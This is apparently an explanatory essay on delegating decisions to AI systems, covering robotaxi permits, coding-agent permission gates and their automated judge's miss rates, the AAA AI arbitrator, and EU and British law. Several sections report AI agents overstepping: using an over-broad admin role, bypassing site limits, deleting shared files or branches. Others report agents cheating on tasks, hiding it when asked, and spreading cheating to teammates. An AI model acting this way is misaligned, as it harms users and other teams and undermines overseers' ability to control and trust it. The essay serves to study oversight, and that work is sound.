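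There is much less evidence about deaths. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have about 1.5 in 127 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have about a one in five chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet would need to drive around 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the human average.

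The 2025 comparisons also drew only on Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They are good evidence about driving on those cities' streets, weaker evidence about Nashville, and almost no evidence about driving on a freeway or in a snowstorm. They count only crashes, so they omit cases such as a car driving through a closed work zone without crashing.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was supposed to be the safe response, so even a fallback needs testing in the situations that trigger it.

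Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended with the first stop, that nobody mentioned the dragging, and that it received the full video ten days later. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play it, that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that staff never pointed out the dragging.

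On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

We can't know whether the crash alone would have led to a suspension, but a lack of candour justifies withdrawing authority more widely than most driving faults do. A regulator can respond to a driving fault by keeping the car off the roads it handles badly. If the company has hidden something, the regulator also has to doubt the records that supported the car's authority everywhere else. The 2026 rules still allow immediate suspension when a company misrepresents safety information.

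### Waymo's freeway ban

The DMV took a narrower approach to Waymo. In May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides. Waymo's June recall report described more than a dozen such incursions. The company resumed freeway rides later in the year.

On 5 November three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV responded on 11 November by barring driverless Waymos from California's freeways, for testing as well as public rides (MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other states too, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It kept serving city streets and kept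 testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which in effect returned it to the first stage there.

Waymo said the incursion on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV nevertheless called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because of repeated incursions into places where people were working (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)). The state defines such a hazard as one where severe injury is substantially likely unless officials act before they finish investigating. The DMV's decision seems reasonable, since Waymo's excellent average record came mostly from other situations and an earlier attempt to fix this problem had failed.

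The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo would do well to present tests on many different work zones and police operations, including ones its engineers didn't use while fixing the software. More ordinary freeway miles would be poor evidence, since most contain no closures.

### Taking over, and giving advice

A Level 3 car drives itself, but the person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. In 2023 California approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for some freeways, in daylight and at no more than 40 mph. The driver could look away from the road but had to respond to a takeover request within ten seconds.

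A car travels about 180 metres in ten seconds at 40 mph, and 290 metres at 65 mph. In simulator tests that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published in 2017, drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Even a driver who takes the wheel in time may not yet understand the traffic, a problem pilots also face when they take over from automation. Low speeds and simple roads help, but only if the system detects early enough that the driver needs to take over. If it doesn't recognise a work zone, for example, it won't warn the driver ten seconds ahead.

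Robotaxis can get help from remote staff. California distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a new goal. Waymo says its remote staff respond to requests from the car while it stays in control of the driving. An assistant might indicate which lane is open, and the car would then determine when it was safe to move over. This division makes a slow connection less dangerous, because nobody has to brake remotely. But an assistant can still cause harm by giving a wrong answer, such as saying that a closed road is open.

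The state also limits the human assistants' authority by task class, letting each assistant handle only the types of request they have been trained and certified for. There must also be enough assistants to handle surges in requests, not just the average number. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos sent requests for help with dark traffic lights at about the same time. Waymo said the surge delayed its responses, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

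Emergency officials can also close an area to the cars. When they send the message closing it, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

### Could a language model have a domain?

An organisation can give a language model something like an operational design domain if ordinary software can check the boundaries. Utah's list of drugs works this way, and a bank could restrict an assistant to refunds below a set sum. Expanding the domain in steps, with new tests for each, would make sense here as it does for driverless cars.

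A model's competence can still change sharply within the boundaries set for it. A $40 refund request may be routine or may depend on an unusual exception in the contract, and the amount doesn't show which. Cars have this problem with construction zones, which can appear overnight on an approved road. It is much more common for language models, because requests that look almost identical can differ greatly in difficulty. No sensor detects that difference, and the model's confidence is an unreliable guide to it.

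The evidence is also harder to collect. Waymo's baseline relies on police reports and estimates of how far people drive, but few offices know how often their employees make mistakes. Miles are a rough unit of exposure, but they are far more comparable than "tasks", which can range from correcting a date to drafting a merger agreement. Once people find an assistant useful, they may also give it harder work without anyone applying to expand its domain.

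An organisation can still check a random sample of cases inside the boundary and narrow the boundary where errors cluster. If a model has many hidden weaknesses, the remaining domain may be much smaller than the range of work the model can usually do well.

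## Coding agents: permission for each kind of action

In programming, organisations already give language models limits that ordinary software can check. A coding agent can read files, edit them, run commands, reach the internet and deploy new code, and its user can permit each action separately. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a range of authority from recommending actions, to taking reversible actions with someone's approval, to acting directly. A coding agent may cover that whole range within one job.

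### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug that charges some customers sales tax twice. With manual approval, the agent can read files freely but needs the developer's approval to change one or run a command. In auto mode, a second AI model approves or blocks the riskier actions instead of the developer. The table applies the rules in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* to this job.

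| Step | Manual approval | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the code and search for the bug | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Edit files inside the project | Asks the developer | Goes ahead |
| Run the tests | Asks the developer | Second model decides |
| Look up tax rules on a website | Asks the developer | Second model decides |
| Upload the fix to the branch (a separate line of work) set up for this job | Asks the developer | Second model decides, and normally allows it |
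| Deploy the fix to the live shop | Asks the developer | Second model blocks it unless the developer has clearly authorised it |

Edits inside the project need no approval in auto mode because the developer can undo them with version control. Running the tests is usually harmless too, but a command can do far more than an edit, so the second model checks each one. Deployment affects customers immediately, and the developer's request for a fix doesn't authorise it, though "fix the bug and put it live" would.

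The second model treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user, or the program stops if no user is present. The Electric Elves had trouble with the opposite rule, under which their Friday agent gained authority when its user didn't answer. An agent that stops overnight leaves work unfinished, but that usually does less harm than an unwanted deployment.

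Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with the checks turned off altogether, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026.

### A second model as the approver

OpenAI's Codex also has a separate reviewer agent, which Osmani (2026) presents in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* as a remedy for approval fatigue. The usefulness of such a reviewer depends on how often it blocks harmless actions and how often it lets dangerous ones through.

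Claude Code's judge receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions that check flags. In tests of the launch version, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full procedure blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted the additional misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

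The 17% figure comes from 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate. Those requests are harder than everyday work, so the result doesn't measure the miss rate in ordinary use, but an approver is most needed when requests are ambiguous.

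Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. At the published rates, the judge would let three or four dangerous actions through and block about 40 harmless ones. Most of its blocks would be mistaken, though the agent would need to do little more than try again after each one. A person spending ten seconds on each action would need almost 28 hours and would have to catch more than 83% of the dangerous ones to do better than the judge.

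Anthropic has since strengthened the judge, whose miss rate on attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents when the choice is theirs, using a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions and almost a million single actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, they did so more than 40% of the time.

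More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

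That may be right, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they turn approvals off, they can only stop it by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if they paid less attention than before. People's reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. The most common were supplying missing technical context or corrections (32%) and finding the agent slow or excessive (17%).

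Watching an agent also works only if the person notices a problem in time. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and a command can delete a database in seconds.

Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. But an agent can easily take 125 actions in a working day, and at that rate one of them would be irreversible on average. Human involvement was also lower on complex work (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Claude made these classifications itself, and Anthropic often couldn't see whether a customer had further checks downstream.

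The main argument against step-by-step approval is that people do it badly. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the actions were fine. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, they got a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if they approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

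The automated judge blocked 89.0% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, but would still have required all those prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting a live business might do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But the fall from 17% to 5% fits the research on complacency.

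Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the difference may be because people doing riskier work were more likely to keep manual approval.

Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do seem to think when a decision matters. Developers are probably right to stop approving every command, since those approvals catch so little. But for the few actions that can't be undone, watching the agent is a poor substitute for approving the action first. For the tax bug, the developer could approve the plan, leave the tests and edits to the automated checks, and personally approve the deployment. With two decisions to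 make instead of dozens, the developer might read both requests before answering.

### Does the agent know when to ask?

The agent can also limit its own authority by stopping to ask. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval before acting.

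When an agent asks more questions on harder tasks, that suggests some awareness of its limits, but Anthropic acknowledges that the rate alone can't show that it asks at the right moments. If an agent fails ten times as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, asking twice as often on the complex ones would still be far too rare.

Experiments that compare a model's predicted success with its actual success are a better test. Models are usually too optimistic before they start a task. ChatGPT was too optimistic about its geometry conjectures, as were the models given Python tasks in the 2025 study *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

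In the same 2025 study, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps, even though they could see which attempts had failed. In another experiment, models had to decide whether to take on jobs where failure was costly. Only some became more realistic after seeing their own failures, and those made much better decisions. The models chose roughly rationally given their own estimates, so their bad decisions came mostly from inaccurate estimates.

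This is another reason to rely on measured success rates, and to add escalation triggers that don't depend on self-assessment. Claude Code's limit of three consecutive blocks is one such trigger, and a team could add others, such as handing over after the same test has failed five times. These triggers stop an agent that is confident but making no progress, though they will sometimes stop one that was about to succeed.

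### Able agents that overstep

An agent that knew its abilities exactly might still exceed its permissions. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. That role would have made the records readable, but Anthropic's automated judge blocked the action because the request covered much less.

Zhu and Cai make a related distinction between an agent choosing better actions, gaining access to more tools, and coming with better authorisation, checking and recovery. They find the first two improvements better documented than the third, and argue for widening an agent's scope only as fast as evidence of all three allows.

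Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, reports cases where Claude overstepped on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, and reached data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew live web access from its internal evaluations. This removed one kind of permission and left Claude's other abilities in use.

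After more serious cybersecurity incidents earlier in the year, Anthropic had identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was sometimes reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Better judgement of its surroundings might fix the first problem, but greater skill alone wouldn't fix recklessness and could make it worse by giving the agent more ways to finish the task.

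Some models overstep far more often than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

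| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact order is uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be partly luck, but luck does not explain the difference between 1% and 50%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

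Low rates on ordinary tasks may not carry over to other work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, which is a good reason to check an agent's logs instead of relying on its account.

Cheating also makes test results less reliable as evidence of competence. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. An organisation that granted authority based on the pass rate would have overestimated the models' honest success rate by more than half. Strict instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Such instructions are worth giving, but they don't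 replace permissions that the agent can't change.

Agents in teams can pick up cheating from each other. In experiments with about 20,000 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A team that catches bad work should therefore both reject it and keep it out of the record that other agents read.

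There is little good data on how often any of this happens in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about sessions that went well, so the collection shows what users complain about but not how often agents misbehave.

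The expected-cost rule needs another term to cover overstepping. If $v_a$ and $v_p$ are the rates at which the AI and the person exceed their instructions, and $H$ is the average harm when they do, the AI should decide when

$$e_aL+v_aH+m<e_pL+v_pH+w$$

One hypothetical coding agent fails at 10% of its tasks and oversteps on 5%, while another fails at 20% and oversteps on 1%. If a failure costs $20 and an overstep $500, the first agent's errors cost an average of $27 per task and the second's cost $9, so the less skilled agent is the better choice. If both instead work on a disposable copy of the project with no network access, so that an overstep costs only $20, the averages fall to $3.00 and $4.20, and the more skilled agent is the better choice.

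## Decisions reserved for people: arbitration and the law

A coding agent can gain wider permissions as evidence of its reliability builds up, but some decisions stay with a person however good the software becomes, because the law or the people affected require it. In arbitration, two sides have a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. Arbitration has become a test of how much software can do before the arbitrator is no longer really deciding.

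### The AI arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, introduced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past arbitration decisions. The system handles only cases argued in writing, which excludes those that depend on whether a witness is believable.

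Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for unpaid work. Both sides must agree to use the system, and the subcontractor pays $2,500, which covers the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The table follows the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its *AI Arbitrator* page.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources | The parties correct and comment on the summaries |
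| Choice of arbitrator | Picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list | A party can object, for example on grounds of bias |
| Key issues | Analyses each issue in dispute | The arbitrator gives feedback, but the parties never see the analysis |
| Award | Drafts a decision with brief reasons, including any damages | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, then signs |

The software can decide who the human arbitrator is, since its choice stands unless someone objects, but it has no authority over the award, which takes effect only when the arbitrator signs it. The award is due within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments. After that, the arbitrator can correct only slips such as arithmetic mistakes.

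The American Arbitration Association describes the software's role in two ways. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules*, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", while its web page says the software "does not make case decisions on its own". These descriptions are consistent only if the arbitrator considers the case afresh. The 2025 version of the rules had the arbitrator "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the AI's decision, and the February 2026 version added "revising as needed". Arbitrators could already rewrite the draft under the 2025 version, so the addition mainly makes clear that they should expect to do so.

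Few people used the system at first. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had produced no award by March 2026, partly because both sides had to agree to use it, and that it still took only construction cases in May. The AAA has since opened it to other commercial disputes, but still only those with two parties and no live witnesses.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says its AI arbitrator settles disputes 20% to 25% faster and cuts costs by 35% or more. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025 and attributed them to early testing. These figures don't measure whether the awards are right. A system trained on construction awards may be much worse at a dispute over a software licence, so the move into commercial cases needs separate evidence of accuracy.

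### An award that a court annulled

In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award after finding that the arbitrator had handed his decision to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars after the other side argued that it came too late. Every legal source in his award was invented, including three court decisions and a scholarly article.

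The court relied on the maxim "he who decides must hear". Sookman (2026) explains that a party has truly had a hearing only if the person who heard the case also decides it. An arbitrator may use AI as a judge uses a law clerk, but the AI must not drive the decision.

The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, said he wrote the award himself and only then asked a legal AI tool for additional sources, which he didn't check. If that is true, he decided the case himself, and a more accurate tool would have prevented the problem. The court inferred otherwise, largely because the invented sources were the only legal support for his reasoning.

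The ruling does not settle the harder case where AI writes sound reasons with real citations and a person signs them after a quick look. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell. As AI tools stop inventing sources, courts will lose their best evidence that a person delegated the decision to AI.

American courts have less power to correct such an award, because they generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would overturn an award. A signed award is therefore nearly irreversible, which makes human review before signing more important.

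### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way, as the refusal of a loan typically does. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The article protects only individuals, so a construction company could not use it.

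Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that judges use to apply the law and those used similarly in arbitration. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override them and stop them. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

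Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may let software make most kinds of significant decision alone. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so approval by someone who hasn't considered the decision doesn't count.

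Most of these limits would apply even to a system that never made a mistake.

| Limit | Would greater accuracy remove it? |
| --- | --- |
| EU right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | No |
| British right to human intervention | No |
| Human oversight under the AI Act | No, though the measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy |
| French rule that only a natural person may be an arbitrator | No |
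| English courts' power to set aside an award for serious irregularity | Partly, because a challenge can fail if the result would have been the same |
| The AAA's restriction to cases without witnesses | Possibly, since the AAA chose it and can change it |

A separate article of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. Being very accurate therefore doesn't exempt a system from supervision.

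### The case for reserving decisions

The most familiar reason to reserve decisions for people is accountability. A person can explain a decision and, unlike software, lose their position over it. But a human arbitrator's signature guarantees less accountability than it seems to, because under the AAA's rules nobody can sue the arbitrator over the award or call them to testify about it. Such protection is common in arbitration and keeps losing parties from harassing arbitrators, but it leaves loss of reputation and removal from the AAA's list as the main sanctions.

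The right to be heard is a stronger reason because it doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. Someone who loses a home or a job has an interest in putting their case to a person who can understand what the loss means and might be persuaded. A correct answer from a system that gave them no chance to argue would not satisfy that interest. The interest matters less when two companies disagree over an invoice.

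The parties' consent can count for or against letting a machine decide. The parties in Quebec had chosen a human arbitrator and were entitled to that person's judgement. If two companies knowingly choose a machine, respect for their choice favours enforcing its decision. American law has not yet settled whether such decisions are enforceable. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg that courts might not enforce an award that no human had signed. The California Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

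The remaining reason to reserve decisions for people is to keep AI systems under human control. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as they cede more control to a system. Their examples include a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed a large Soviet missile attack and people found the error by checking other sources. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

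Better accuracy doesn't answer this argument. An institution applies the expected-cost rule to one task class at a time, so it could make a thousand sensible grants of authority without assessing their combined effect. It might then have no one left who could run it without the software, or notice that the software was pursuing the wrong goal. However, Mitchell and colleagues oppose systems that can write and run their own code beyond any limits people set, which are very different from software that drafts awards about unpaid invoices. The danger of losing control is a good reason to keep people in charge of widening and withdrawing an AI's authority, but a much weaker reason to have a person make every small decision.

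### People also make wrong decisions

Reserving a decision for people can also cause harm if they make more mistakes than the software. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York judges' bail decisions with those of an algorithm that predicted which defendants would fail to appear in court. They estimated that the algorithm could have jailed up to 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in missed court appearances. The estimate comes from historical records, and judges may care about things the algorithm did not account for. Even if the true figure were a quarter of that, many people would have been jailed because judges made the decisions instead of the algorithm.

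If a human hearing costs more than a claim is worth, the claim may go undecided unless an AI decides it.

A right of appeal can answer much of this objection. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong, while a person would get 80 wrong. All 40 people who lost because of those errors appeal to a person, and so do 160 who lost fairly. If the person is right 92% of the time on every kind of case, the person will correct about 37 of the software's mistakes and introduce about 13 new ones. That leaves 16 errors, far fewer than either would make alone.

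The benefit depends on who appeals. If more than 460 of the 960 people who lost fairly appeal, the reviews introduce more mistakes than they correct. The benefit also depends on the human reviewer being good at the cases the software got wrong, which may be the hardest ones. Appeals do little for people who don't know they have been wronged or can't wait. Still, letting software decide first and a person decide on appeal can respect the right to be heard while keeping most of the accuracy.

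### Does a human reviewer improve the results?

Laws that require a human reviewer are often based on the assumption that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured performance differences in standard deviations so that they could combine results from different tasks.

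| Person and AI together, compared with | Average difference |
| --- | --- |
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone | -0.23 |
| Whichever did better alone, where that was the person | +0.46 |
| Whichever did better alone, where that was the AI | -0.54 |
| Whichever did better alone, on tasks of deciding | -0.27 |
| Whichever did better alone, on tasks of creating something | +0.19 |

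The last figure could be due to chance, since few of the experiments involved creating anything.

In one experiment, people alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. People who were better than the AI at the task could apparently tell when to accept its answer, while people who were worse overruled it at the wrong times.

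Simple arithmetic shows why reviewing a good system is hard. Suppose an AI is right with probability $a$ on yes-or-no decisions. A reviewer overturns a share $c$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones. Review improves accuracy only if

$$f<\frac{c(1-a)}{a}$$

If a system is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer overturns less than 5.6% of the system's correct answers. If the system is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to 0.5%. A reviewer who improves one system's accuracy can therefore reduce the accuracy of a better system.

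Newer trials with doctors mostly fit the pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2025 trial by much of the same team, on how to treat patients, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by about 6.5 points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone. The doctors may have learned to use the tool better, or the tool may be better suited to helping with treatment decisions.

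Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors in Pakistan who had training in AI handled wrong advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice had errors planted in half the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice contained no errors. The first group therefore let through many mistakes they could have caught, as complacent operators do in control rooms.

Review has done better in some ordinary clinics. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, clinicians with an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors over nearly 40,000 visits. The Swedish mammography trial also found that AI support increased cancer detection. Both studies compared people using AI with people working without it, so neither shows whether the AI would have done better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found large gains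 when they compared people with and without AI.

Error counts can also undervalue a reviewer who makes several minor mistakes but prevents a very serious one. In most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, people saw the AI's answer on every case, so the results provide little evidence about dividing cases between person and machine beforehand, as CoDoC does with medical images.

### Approving a choice that software has framed

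A person can have the final say and still have little influence on the outcome. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who approves a shortlist that software has ranked and filtered. Suppose that in each search the software shortlists ten of 200 applicants, and that the shortlist includes the best candidate 80% of the time. Even a recruiter with perfect judgement will then miss the best candidate in one search out of five, and cannot tell from the shortlist which searches those are.

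Software can also frame a choice without hiding anything, by putting one option first, summarising the evidence for it more fully, or making disagreement take an extra hour. Bader offers no data on how often this happens, but the consultants who followed GPT-4 in choosing the wrong brand had all the evidence.

In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally grants or refuses the loan. By that reasoning, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having a person sign off on an automated result.

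The AI arbitrator gives the human arbitrator much more to work with than a score, but it also frames the case by summarising the submissions, defining the issues and analysing them before the human arbitrator gets to the award. The parties can correct the summaries, which is a real safeguard, but not the analysis, where a missed defence might do more damage. The human arbitrator can go back to the original documents, but the $2,500 fee limits how long that can take. Even the whole fee would pay for only about six hours of an arbitrator's time at $400 an hour.

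The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. That would help, but a low rate of overturned decisions could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that arbitrators don't read them closely. The AAA could find out by having arbitrators decide a random sample of cases from the original documents before they see the draft. If they disagreed with the draft in 15% of those cases, but changed it in only 2% of cases where they saw it before deciding, the drafts would be influencing many of the decisions they sign.

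## Proposals for recording what an AI may decide

The American Arbitration Association's rules set out which steps its software takes and which the human arbitrator takes. Many organisations have nothing comparable for their AI agents. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a survey in which 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security work under a strict policy, while 39% said they used it informally, with no policy. A team without a written record has to work out what its AI may do from software settings and people's memories.

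### A contract for a billing agent

Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes that organisations write a "delegation contract" for each AI agent that can act in their regular work. The contract is an internal record, not a legal agreement. It covers the agent's purpose, permissions and level of autonomy, the evidence it needs before acting, when it must hand over to a person, and the events after which someone must approve it again (recertification).

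Holmström's main example is an agent that handles customers' billing questions.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Advisory | Look up the account, draft a reply and suggest where to route the case | Check and send every reply, and update records |
| 2. Conditional automation | Send a standard invoice-status reply if the evidence is complete and nothing requires a handover | Handle exceptions, complaints and fee waivers |
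| 3. Delegated execution | Answer and close a narrow class of routine cases | Monitor results, investigate incidents, and renew or withdraw the authority |

For example, an agent at Tier 2 can tell a customer whether an invoice has been paid only if it has the invoice record, the account status, an approved help article and a match in the ledger. If the customer asks the company to waive a $40 late fee, the agent must pass the request to a person.

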